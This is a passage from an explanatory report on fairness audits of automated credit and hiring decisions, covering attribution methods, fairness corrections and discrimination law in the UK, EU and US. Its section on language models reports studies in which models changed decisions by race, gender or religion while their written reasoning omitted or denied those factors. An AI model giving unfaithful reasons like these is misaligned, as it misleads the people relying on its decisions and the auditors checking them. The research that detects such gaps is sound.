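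*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by the same researchers, argues more broadly that inspecting explanations after the fact cannot certify that a model is fair. It starts from the demanding condition that people who are alike in every relevant respect should receive the same explanations whatever their group. Checking this fully requires knowing what explanation a person would have received as a member of another group, which the explanations people did receive don't show.

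For instance, a woman whose employer underpays women would have had a higher income if she had been a man, and so a different explanation. Working that out requires a causal diagram, which has its own difficulties.

The argument is convincing about certificates, but it is a weaker reason to ignore explanations. A single explanation can still expose discrimination, as in the Finnish credit case.

Explanations can reveal possible unfairness even when outcomes are equal. The survey gives the example of two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get a loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt. If the lender raised its cut-off, that applicant could be the first to be refused.

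*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) looks for such differences in credit decisions. It matches each applicant with a financially similar person from the other racial group, because changing only the race in an applicant's file would leave any proxies for race unchanged. The paper does not claim that these matches reveal a causal effect. As with any explanatory attribute, discrimination may also have shaped the financial features used for matching.

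### Corrections that change which inputs look important

An explanation can become out of date when the developer makes a model fairer. Anderson and Visweswaran trained four kinds of model to predict urinary infections in children, reoffending, and serious bleeding in heart patients. They then retrained each model to bring it closer to equalised odds between Black and non-Black people, and compared the order of importance of the inputs before and after. Their measure was the rank correlation:

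rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of inputs and d is how many places an input has moved. The result is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. With the seven inputs in the infection data, swapping two neighbouring inputs gives 0.96.

For logistic regression the correlation was about 0.96 on all three datasets, so the order barely changed. For the neural networks it was 0.61 on the infection data and 0.67 on the reoffending data. The change could also differ by race. In a random forest trained on the reoffending data, the correlation was 0.72 for Black defendants and 0.87 for the others. On the bleeding data, where the models had shown little unfairness before the change, the correlation for patients as a whole was above 0.9 for every kind of model.

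Two of these results are weaker evidence than they seem. The retrained neural network for infections caught only about 1% of them, compared with 53% before, so its new explanation describes a model that no doctor would use. The researchers also mark some rankings as significantly different when their test only failed to show, at a strict threshold, that the rankings were related. One pair of rankings marked this way has a correlation of 0.89, which can result from moving just one of the seven inputs two places. The sizes of the correlations are therefore more informative than the significance marks.

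A correction has to change something, so a new ranking of features by importance is not a fault in itself. But a bank that explained its model to a regulator in January and corrected it in March needs to produce a new explanation, preferably with separate results for each group.

### Reasons written by language models

Employers and lenders can also give a résumé or an application to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and ask for a decision with reasons. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike Shapley values, these reasons aren't calculated to add up to the decision.

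*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two faults in the reasons a model gives for its answer. Reasons are incomplete if they omit a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if they cite one that did not. Suppose a model picks a woman over a man for a nursing job because of her sex, but writes that it chose her for her problem-solving skills. Its reasons are incomplete because they leave out her sex, and also unsound if her skills did not influence the choice.

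*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues found that models often gave stereotyped answers and justified them without mentioning the stereotype. More recent experiments test for the same problem in decisions like those an auditor would examine.

#### Changing names on résumés

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job candidates. They varied the name on each résumé to suggest a Black or white candidate, or a man or a woman, and told the models in several ways not to discriminate. With simple instructions, the models chose candidates from each group for interviews at nearly the same rate.

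The gaps appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and location and a description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For one model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from about 2 points to 11. Removing the phrases about diversity from the description of Meta made little difference.

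Asking three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An auditor who tests a model with a shorter prompt than the employer uses may therefore miss a gap.

The researchers then checked the models' stated reasons for mentions of race or gender. In the conditions with significant gaps, keyword searches and a review by another language model found none. They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the signal of race or gender changed the decision, but there was no acknowledgement of this in the model's reasoning. With none in 63 cases, the true rate of acknowledgement in that setting is unlikely to be above 5%.

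Deleting names would not solve the problem. In another test, the résumés had no names but listed an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white university, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. Because a college may also signal prestige or region, Karvonen and Marks checked whether race contributed to the gap. They used separate data to find the patterns inside four open models that correspond to race and gender, then neutralised those patterns. The gap shrank, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause. An auditor can run this test only with access to a model's internal workings.

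#### Searching for factors that the reasons omit

A name test finds only the factors that someone thought to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search:

1. A language model reads 30 of the files and suggests factors that might affect decisions.
2. For each factor, it writes two versions of a file, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes or reverses it.
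3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
4. A statistical test compares how often the decision changes in each direction, with a correction for the number of factors.
5. Another language model checks whether the reasons cite the factor.

They call an effect unmentioned if the reasons cite the factor in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. They tested seven models on three tasks and found the following unmentioned effects:

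| Task | Files | Models affected by gender | Models affected by race, ethnicity or religion | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 | 5 | Spanish (1 model) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 | 2 | Good English (3 models), formal tone (2 models) |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 | 4 | None |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 points, and those of gender, race, ethnicity and religion all favoured women or minorities. About a third of the effects had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, so the smaller ones are uncertain. To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain factors. The method found 85% of the preferences they had told the model to hide, and flagged none that the model stated openly.

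In one loan example, Claude Sonnet 4 was given the same finances twice, with a different sentence about the applicant's religion each time. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. Overall, its approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions. It cited religion in its reasons in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

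That last figure needs care because a language model may give different answers to the same question. The published results imply that about 350 of the 2,500 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of minority religions and 130 against. If the 130 changes against were random, about 130 of the 220 in favour probably were too, leaving about 90 that religion caused. A model that cited religion in all of those 90 cases and no others would have cited it in only 26% of the changed decisions, and the effect would still be classified as unmentioned.

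The conclusion still holds in this example. At a rate of 12.4%, religion came up in about 43 of the 350 cases. Even if all 43 were among the 90 cases that religion caused, religion was missing from the reasons in about half of those 90.

Another weakness of the 30% rule is that it counts a denial as a mention. Grok 4.1 Fast's explanations mentioned demographic factors far more often than those of the other models, and in loan decisions they described these factors as irrelevant. If such a factor still changes the decision, the denial is false, which is worse than not mentioning the factor. Yet the method drops the effect from its list. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule removes too many effects for this model. An auditor should record separately whether a factor changed the decision and whether the stated reasons cited, dismissed or omitted it.

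The researchers stress that a factor missing from an explanation is not necessarily improper. For example, a lender might have a good reason to prefer a clearly written application, even if the model's explanation didn't include that reason.

#### What other experiments add

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared thirteen models on résumés with male and female names. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest kind of model tested, favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points. Testing only for harm to women would have missed the bias in those ten. The experiment measured outcomes, so it doesn't show whether the models' reasons mentioned gender.

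Comparing groups only with each other can also hide an effect. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés that had male or female names with identical résumés that had no name. One model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score with either kind of name than with none. The scores for male and female names differed little, so comparing only those would have hidden the drop.

*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) changes names in sentencing and lending cases, for instance replacing "James Smith" with "Jamal Washington" in an otherwise identical drugs case. It also describes a way to limit the language model's role in decisions. For a loan, the model only classifies the applicant's credit, job and debts. A fixed rule then gives 2 points for good credit and 1 each for a stable job and low debt, and approves anyone with at least 2 points.

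When a fixed rule turns the model's classifications into a decision, the rule and the classifications fully explain that decision. The bias could still enter earlier, if the model classifies the same work history as "stable" for James and "unstable" for Jamal. To check for this, an auditor would change the names again and compare the classifications.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* tells the model what the decision was and asks only for a justification. This can show whether a model justifies the same refusal differently for different groups, but not whether the reasons drove the decision, because the model didn't make the decision.

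*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations help people or other models predict how a model will behave. In the paper's test, a predictor reads a model's explanation of one answer and guesses the model's answer to a slightly different question.

Explanations can help on average and still fail where discrimination is at issue. In one of its examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000, and stressed her occupation. When the researchers made her Black and divorced but kept the same job, the model reversed its prediction. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. (Both changed at once, so the example doesn't show which one mattered.)

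### What the critics get right

*Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson, 2021) lists the features an explanation tool needs to reveal bias and checks four tools against that list using the COMPAS data. All four could identify influential inputs, but none had a feature for examining the effect of protected attributes or of mistakes in preparing the data. Only one, IBM's AI Explainability 360, included any measure of fairness.

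The checklist records whether a tool has a feature, not how well the feature works. The simplest tool, the weights of a logistic regression, showed that being under 25 and being African American were the inputs that most raised a defendant's risk rating. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure a gap between groups or reveal proxies, so Alikhademi and colleagues are right that an auditor has to do further work.

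Deck and colleagues object more to what people claim about the tools than to the tools themselves. They want anyone who says that explanations improve fairness to specify the method, the kind of fairness, how the method improves it, and who benefits. They also warn against treating low importance for race or sex as a goal. For example, if richer students can afford to retake an admissions test, the same score may mean different things in different groups, and a model that doesn't use group membership may misjudge some students.

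Some of the critics they cite conclude that fairness audits don't need explanations at all. Audits can measure a gap without explanations, but approval rates alone could not have shown that the retrained census model had replaced sex with proxies.

Shapley values for the gap itself and PreCoF, which both compare groups directly, are among the methods that best withstand these criticisms. So are the experiments with language models, which change a factor and observe the decision instead of relying on the model's explanation of it. None of these methods uses an ordinary list of important inputs to judge fairness.

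### Checks an auditor can run

1. Recompute the total gap from the decisions themselves, using group data that the lender didn't select. Do this again after every retraining or correction, and compare the result with the sum of the inputs' contributions. If they differ, check whether the software divided a gap in predicted probabilities instead of approvals.

2. Compare fidelity by group. For a surrogate, calculate how often it matches the model in each group, and also its approval rate in each group. In the example above, the matching rates of 94% and 92% look harmless, but the approval rates of 58% and 50% reveal that the surrogate has lost 10 points of the real gap.

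3. Repeat the explanation with a second method that works differently. LIME and SHAP are a poor pair for this, because the usual versions of both ignore correlations between inputs, so they can agree and both miss a proxy. A search for counterfactuals is a better partner for either one. If two methods disagree about which input matters, change that input in a sample of files and run the model.

4. Test stated reasons by changing inputs. Use the employer's or lender's full prompt and the version of the model now in use, since companies replace language models often. Submit some files twice without changing anything, to see how many decisions change by chance. Small tests are not enough. If 14% of decisions change, as in the religion example, an auditor needs about 1,200 pairs of files to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect.

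## Deciding whether an explained disparity is justified

Suppose all these checks hold up and the auditor can confidently attribute a lender's gap to income. This identifies a cause but doesn't show that the gap is justified, although the lender will probably say that of course it lends by income and consider the matter closed. The gap would also come from income if the lender recorded income less accurately for one group, or gave it far more weight than repayment records support.

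### Explaining a decision and justifying it

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two problems with rules that a computer has learned from data. People may be unable to understand how the rules work, or they may understand this and still not see why anyone should decide that way. Explanation methods help with the first problem but do little about the second.

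With income, most people supply the missing reasoning without noticing. They assume that higher earners find it easier to repay, so an explanation that mentions income feels like a justification. This doesn't work with stranger inputs. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, mention a lender that rejects an applicant for using an Android phone instead of an iPhone. That may explain the refusal completely, but most applicants would want to hear more. (It need not be unlawful, because the phone someone owns is not a protected attribute, though the rule could still discriminate indirectly.)

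Selbst and Barocas conclude that judging whether a model's rules are defensible requires both an explanation of the model and knowledge of how its developers built it and why they built it that way.

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer make a similar distinction in *Beyond Explainability* (2021). An explanation describes a system and can be checked against that system alone, while a justification relies on an outside standard, such as a statute or an agreed purpose. A lender and its critic can therefore agree on every Shapley value and still disagree about whether the gap is acceptable. Discrimination law provides one such standard and also determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

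### The legal steps and who has to prove them

In the UK, the cause of a disparity can determine whether it can be justified. Sargeant and Magnusson explain that direct discrimination cannot be justified there, however good the motive. The Equality Act makes some exceptions, notably for age. A lender can't avoid the rule by replacing a protected attribute with an input that corresponds to it exactly. British courts have treated both pregnancy and a statutory retirement age that differed between men and women as equivalent to sex. A model that gives points for "husband" might well fall under the same rule.

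A decision-maker can justify indirect discrimination, and courts approach the question in steps:

| Step | UK | US employment law |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantage | The claimant shows that a rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage | The claimant proves that a particular practice causes a disparate impact |
| Reason | The decision-maker proves that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim | The employer proves that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity |
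| Alternative | The decision-maker has to deal with this as part of showing that the rule is necessary | The claimant proves that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact |

European Union law is broadly the same as the UK's, and requires the means to be appropriate and necessary. The American steps come from Title VII, as described in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) by the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that interprets the law for federal agencies.

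Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a shop manager who sets a minimum height so that all staff can reach the high shelves. Women are shorter on average, so the rule puts them at a disadvantage. The aim is legitimate, but a stepladder would probably achieve it. In the UK, the manager would have to show why a stepladder wouldn't be adequate, whereas in the US a rejected applicant would have to prove that it works just as well.

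The party that has to prove a point loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, so legislators and judges have fought over the rules on who must prove what. In *Wards Cove* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, and that the workers had to persuade the court that there was no good one. Congress reversed this in 1991 but kept the judgment's requirement that workers identify the specific practice that causes a gap. It was not enough for the workers in that case to show that a cannery's unskilled workforce was mostly non-white and its other staff mostly white.

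### Taking income through the test

A hypothetical lender approves anyone whose payslips show at least 3,000 dollars a month. The payslips leave out income from second jobs, benefits and other sources. In both groups, people whose total income reaches 3,000 dollars a month repay 90% of the time, and the rest repay 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Payslips show 3,000 dollars or more | 600 | 420 |
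| Payslips show less, but total income reaches 3,000 dollars | 20 | 120 |
| Total income is below 3,000 dollars | 380 | 460 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The lender approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B, and the payslip rule produces the whole 18-point gap.

**Is the input relevant to the aim?** The aim is to lend to people who will repay. Of the approved applicants, 90% repay, compared with 47% of those refused, so payslip income is clearly relevant. If the score used more inputs, the auditor would also check whether income still predicts repayment after accounting for the others, and whether its weight in the score matches how much it improves the prediction.

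Whether an input is relevant depends on the decision. Sargeant and Magnusson accept postcodes in pricing flood insurance, because they carry information about land and past floods, but not in university admissions. They reject hair length in lending, even where it correlates with gender, because nobody can say how it would affect repayment. Their general rule is that an input is legitimate if it would belong in a true model of the outcome. This rule is harder to apply than the examples suggest, since a postcode doesn't cause floods either. An input's legitimacy depends on whether it stands in for a relevant factor, such as low-lying ground, or for a protected attribute.

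**Is the input accurate for both groups?** It is less accurate for group B. Among people whose income reaches 3,000 dollars, payslips fail to show it for 20 of 620 in group A (3%) and 120 of 540 in group B (22%). The lender could still truthfully say that it applies the same income rule to everyone.

**Can the lender replace it?** The lender could ask for bank statements from the 980 people whose payslips fall short. It would then approve 62% of group A and 54% of group B, so the gap would fall from 18 percentage points to 8. The 140 extra borrowers would repay as often as the existing ones.

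However, the check would cost the lender about 39,000 dollars, at 40 dollars per applicant. The extra loans would bring in 42,000 dollars if the average profit per loan is 300 dollars, but only 35,000 if it is 250. It is therefore debatable whether the alternative is as good for the lender, and the outcome of the case could depend on who bears the burden of proof.

The remaining 8 points reflect a real difference in incomes. The lender has a good case for them, at least until someone finds an equally accurate way to predict repayment that narrows the gap further.

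### Estimation parity

Sargeant and Magnusson propose a formal way to separate real differences between groups from a model's mistakes. For each person, they define

estimation error = predicted chance of the outcome − true chance of the outcome

Conditional estimation parity holds if, among people who are alike in the legitimate inputs, the average error is the same in every group:

average error among people with legitimate inputs L in group G = average error among everyone with legitimate inputs L

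Suppose the payslip lender predicts a 90% chance of repayment for people whose payslips show 3,000 dollars and 47% for everyone else. Among applicants whose total income reaches 3,000 dollars, the true chance is 90% in both groups. The lender's average prediction for these applicants is 88.6% in group A and 80.5% in group B, so it underestimates their chance of repayment by 1.4 percentage points in group A and 9.5 in group B.

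The 8-point gap that comes from real differences in income would also violate demographic parity, but not conditional estimation parity. Sargeant and Magnusson argue that conditional estimation parity is closer to the law, because a modeller is responsible for estimation errors but not for every real difference between groups. They also warn that forcing equal predictions when true risks differ could harm the protected group.

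Nobody observes anyone's true chance of repaying, so the error is hard to assess, as Sargeant and Magnusson acknowledge. An auditor can estimate it for groups if the lender approves a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. Without such data, a lender can always describe its gap as a true difference. The measure also allows true differences that past discrimination has produced, such as lower pay, though a court can still consider those when deciding whether a rule is proportionate.

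#### The Finnish credit case

Sargeant and Magnusson apply their framework to the Finnish credit case, in which a man would have got credit if he had been a woman. The scoring system calculated how common bad credit records were in various groups of the population and gave applicants points accordingly. The tribunal accepted that assessing creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, and then considered the inputs:

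| Input | The tribunal's view |
|---|---|
| Gender | EU law bars its use as an actuarial factor in financial services |
| First language | It separates people on ethnic lines without a compelling reason |
| Place of residence | The company had no evidence that data about an area showed whether a particular resident could repay |
| Age | Not acceptable here, though it might be for young people with little credit history |

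The tribunal said that a creditworthiness assessment should look at the individual's own credit history, income and assets. It objected to a decision based solely on other people's behaviour. Objecting to any use of other people's behaviour would have ruled out credit scoring, since a lender only knows that income matters because earlier borrowers with low incomes defaulted more often.

The case fits the legal steps better than it fits the formula. Sargeant and Magnusson reason that the tribunal saw no legitimate difference in creditworthiness between language groups, so the difference in scores must be an estimation error. But a ruling that a difference must not count doesn't show that the difference doesn't exist. They make the same point about insurance, where the European Court of Justice stopped insurers from charging men and women different premiums even though sex can be relevant to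 risk.

### What a smaller gap costs

An alternative can also be a different model, and developers have several ways to train one with a smaller gap. Begley and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses as the permitted gap shrinks. The table shows some of their results for demographic parity. The gap is between men and women in the census models and between racial groups in the COMPAS models. Agarwal and Zhang are the lead authors of the two training methods.

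| Largest gap allowed | Census, Agarwal | COMPAS, Agarwal | COMPAS, Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 84.71% | 74.05% | 75.19% |
| 8 points | 84.32% | 74.05% | 75.19% |
| 6 points | 83.94% | 73.77% | 75.19% |
| 4 points | 83.82% | 73.67% | 74.62% |
| 2 points | 83.29% | 73.11% | 74.15% |
| 1 point | 83.29% | 73.11% | 74.15% |

On the census data, cutting the permitted gap from 10 points to 2 lowers accuracy by 1.42 points, which means 142 more mistakes per 10,000 people. Going from 6 points to 4 lowers accuracy by only 0.12 points, going from 4 to 2 lowers it by 0.53, and the last step, below 2, doesn't lower it at all. Some of this unevenness is probably due to chance. The table starts at a gap of 10 points, about half the uncorrected network's 19.3, so it leaves out the accuracy lost in getting from 19.3 to 10.

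The choice of method can matter more than the limit on the gap. On the COMPAS data, Zhang's method with a gap of at most 1 point was slightly more accurate than Agarwal's with a gap of up to 10. A developer who had tried only Agarwal's method would have concluded that a smaller gap had to cost accuracy. (The difference is a tenth of a percentage point, or about one defendant, so the two models are best described as equally accurate.)

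When Begley and colleagues used Zhang's method on the census data to reduce the equalised odds gap from 2 points to 1, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 75.4%. That is roughly the accuracy of predicting a low income for everybody, which treats the sexes equally but is useless. When they used the same method to correct an existing model instead of training a new one, accuracy at the same gap was 83.5%. A company could truthfully quote the 75.4% to argue that making its model fairer would reduce accuracy too much, so an auditor should ask which methods the company tried, and try some herself.

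An accuracy figure also leaves out properties of a model that could matter to a court. Agarwal's method produces a model that decides partly at random, so two identical applicants can get different decisions. Some other methods require each applicant's sex as an input when making decisions, which could turn an attempt to reduce indirect discrimination into direct discrimination.

Sargeant and Magnusson add that searching for a less discriminatory algorithm shouldn't replace searching for less discriminatory alternatives in general, which may include not using an algorithm at all. For the payslip lender, using bank statements would reduce the disparity more than any new way of training a model on payslips.

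### Who decides whether the cost is acceptable

Someone has to judge whether the smaller gap justifies losing 1.42 points of accuracy, because the table can't show this. Suppose the predictions were loan decisions, and each wrongly refused applicant cost the lender 300 dollars in lost profit, while each wrongly approved one cost it 5,000 dollars. The 142 extra mistakes would then cost between about 43,000 and 710,000 dollars, depending on which kind they were. If half of the 10,000 applicants were women and the gap narrowed only because more of them got loans, an 8-point reduction would mean 400 more loans for women.

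In practice, the developer often decides by default when they choose the most accurate model and never record the alternatives. In a legal dispute, the answer depends on the country. British courts weigh the needs of the business against the seriousness of the harm to the group, so a small loss of accuracy would not automatically rule out an alternative. American law requires the alternative to be equally effective, and the Office of Legal Counsel includes cost and other burdens in that comparison. If the cost or effectiveness of an alternative is "reasonably debatable", the office would leave the choice to the employer.

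On the office's view, the 1.42 points would probably be enough to justify rejecting the fairer model, and an employer in the payslip lender's position would probably win too. The office argues that an employer who turns down a worse or more expensive method probably does so for that reason, not because of race. This is a fair inference about motive but a less convincing test of whether a practice is necessary, because almost any change costs something, and an employer could reject an alternative that would greatly reduce a gap in order to save a trivial amount.

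Accuracy can be a biased measure of effectiveness. If supervisors marked down good workers from one group, a model that corrects for this will look less accurate when an auditor tests it against the supervisors' ratings. The auditor should find out how reliable the recorded outcomes are before accepting any estimate of how much reducing the disparity would lower accuracy.

It would help if a company recorded the models it considered, with the disparity and cost of each, and had a named manager sign off on the choice. A court or regulator could then review an actual decision, though the choice could still be wrong.

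### American law in late 2026

Disparate impact remains part of American law, but federal agencies have largely stopped using it. An executive order in April 2025 made its enforcement a low priority. By that September, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many banks, had removed disparate impact from its examination manual, according to the Oklahoma Bankers Association's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025).

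#### Credit

The biggest change in credit law is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's new rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, which removes the "effects test". Under that test, a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. The new rule still covers neutral criteria that act as proxies, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to help or harm people because of a protected attribute. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, quotes the old and new texts.

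The National Fair Housing Alliance challenged the rule in a federal court in Washington. Rouzer reports that the National Urban League and its co-plaintiff filed their case in Massachusetts on 29 October, with NCLC among their lawyers.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (12 June 2026) bases its legal argument on the Act's wording, which forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" certain attributes. It reads this phrase as referring to a lender's reasons, not the effects of its decisions. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act, by contrast, contain phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect", which the Supreme Court has read as covering effects.

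NCLC replies that Congress modelled the credit law on the Supreme Court's approach in *Griggs* (1971), the case that established disparate impact, and that agencies and courts then accepted the effects test for about 50 years. The office's argument is stronger on the text, but NCLC's is stronger on the history. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a court could reject the bureau's reading.

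#### Employment

Title VII mentions disparate impact explicitly, so the government can't argue that the statute leaves it out. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June narrows it instead. It declares the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional, because they can make an employer liable for unequal effects whatever its likely intent, and so push it to make decisions by race. The office sets three limits on claims:

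- An employer only has to show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are presumed to be job-related.
- A claimant has to prove that the specific practice caused the gap, and outside factors or the employer's other practices did not.
- A claimant has to prove that an available alternative would have less impact and work equally well.

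The last two limits build on what the statute already requires, but the first changes the second legal step considerably. In *Griggs*, a power company required a high school diploma and a passing score on a general intelligence test. It lost because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job. Under the office's reading, high school diplomas and aptitude tests would have a presumption in their favour.

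The existing guidelines require much more. An employer whose selection process has an adverse impact has to validate it, for example by showing that test scores correlate with performance at work. The office counts 34 essential items of documentation for that kind of study alone, and complains that typical employers find such requirements incomprehensible. The complaint about paperwork is fair, but a study of whether scores predict performance is also the best evidence that a hiring model is job-related. Without one, an employer may not know whether its model works.

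Zheliabovskii (2026) explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private lawsuits. A rejected applicant can still sue, and the courts do not have to agree with the Office of Legal Counsel. In *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026), the National Women's Law Center criticises the administration's approach and lists AI résumé reviews among the practices that block qualified workers. It is unclear whether the presumption in favour of aptitude tests would extend to a model that ranks résumés.

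#### Other enforcers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also stopped bringing disparate impact claims, a decision it made on 7 August 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* argues that almost any policy affects some groups differently, so disparate impact theory gives officials too much discretion over whom to pursue. The FTC will still bring cases of intentional discrimination, including cases where a neutral policy hides the intent.

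Fourteen state attorneys general take the opposite view in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. They say that protections against unjustified disparate impact remain legal and enforceable, and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite statutes. The states include California, New York and Illinois, so many large lenders and employers have to take this position seriously. NCLC adds that claimants can still bring mortgage claims under the Fair Housing Act, although the federal housing department has proposed repealing its own rules on disparate impact.

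### Evidence about the model and evidence about outcomes

If federal credit law covers only intentional discrimination, evidence about how a model makes decisions becomes more important than evidence about its outcomes. An 18-point gap alone would not break the law, but refusing someone because of their sex would. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on credit, a decision made without considering a protected attribute falls outside the Act because it would be the same if that attribute were different. An auditor can test this by changing the sex on an applicant's file and running the model again.

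This test would not detect a lender that deliberately uses a proxy, but the lender can still be liable for intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that a creditor discriminates intentionally if it chooses a neutral characteristic because it believes that characteristic correlates with a protected one. It cites an employer that targets people with a particular pension status because it assumes they are older.

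This rule fits machine learning poorly because a model can come to rely on a proxy that no person chose, as the retrained census model did with "relationship". In the UK, a lender's good intentions would be no defence if a court treated such an input as an exact proxy. Under the new American credit rule, the lender could answer that it never intended to favour men.

An explanation of the model can't show whether that answer is true. Shapley values can show that "relationship" accounts for most of a gap, but not why the developers included it. The developers' emails, design notes and earlier test results are better evidence of their reasons. Selbst and Barocas would already have an auditor look at evidence about the people who built the model, and the shift to intent makes that evidence even more important.

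Attribution methods have a clearer use in employment cases, where a claimant has to identify the practice that caused the gap. If an employer uses a résumé model, a test and an interview, the claimant can compare selection rates at each stage, then use Shapley values to see which of the model's inputs matter. But Title VII lets a claimant treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. An employer might use the same methods to argue that the elements can be separated, so the claimant must challenge each input individually.

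Evidence about outcomes is still necessary even on the federal government's view. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one factor from which a court may infer intentional discrimination. A claimant must also compare gaps in outcomes to prove that an alternative has less impact. Under state, British and EU law, and in American housing cases, a measured disadvantage is still the usual starting point. But the quality of the statistics may be challenged more. The FTC criticises guessing race from surnames and addresses because of its high error rates for minorities, and calls the four-fifths rule suspect.

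Companies may now stop looking for disparities. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the employment opinion makes it harder to decide whether to keep testing for unintended bias. This is partly because the office claims that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that finds a disparity and switches to a fairer model might fear a lawsuit from the people who lose out. But if it refuses a fairer model that is equally effective, it risks liability for disparate impact.

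An employer that compares several models before using any of them is probably legally safer than one that replaces a model after seeing whom it selected. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had discriminated by throwing out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to offer everyone a fair opportunity.

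## Explanations owed to a person and evidence needed for an audit

An employer that compares several hiring models before choosing one will have figures on how each treats women and men. A woman the chosen model rejects will probably never see those figures. Any explanation the law entitles her to will be about her own application.

The two kinds of information differ in most practical respects:

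| | Explanation for a person | Evidence for an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | The person refused | A regulator, court or auditor |
| What data it needs | One file and access to the model | Decisions on many people, ideally with later outcomes |
| Does it compare people? | Not usually | Always |
| Does it need protected attributes? | Only if the model uses them | Yes, recorded or estimated |
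| What it may reveal about others | Usually nothing | Their personal data |
| What it may reveal about the model | Which inputs mattered, and sometimes where the cut-off lies | Little from outcomes alone, a lot if the auditor examines the model |

An auditor therefore runs into privacy law and trade secrets much sooner than a company that explains one refusal.

### How a true reason can hide a gap

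The lender that required payslips showing at least 3,000 dollars a month refused 400 people in group A and 580 in group B. It could send all 980 the same letter, explaining that their payslips showed too little income. The letter would be true, specific and useful, since the applicants would learn what to change.

Counting second jobs and other sources, 120 of the 580 refused applicants in group B (21%) had enough income, compared with 20 of the 400 in group A (5%). Any of these 140 people might notice the mistake in their own case, but they could not tell from the letter that it happened about four times as often to refused applicants in group B as to those in group A.

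### American credit notices

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

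The official commentary on the regulation says that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful. It also lets the lender name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. A lender can therefore comply while leaving the applicant to guess whether length of residence is a proxy for something else.

The Act itself requires lenders to give reasons, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2026 rule on disparate impact leaves that duty in place. A refused applicant can still demand the lender's reasons but, under the bureau's interpretation, can't use the Act to challenge the unintended effect of those reasons on a protected group.

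### The right to an explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

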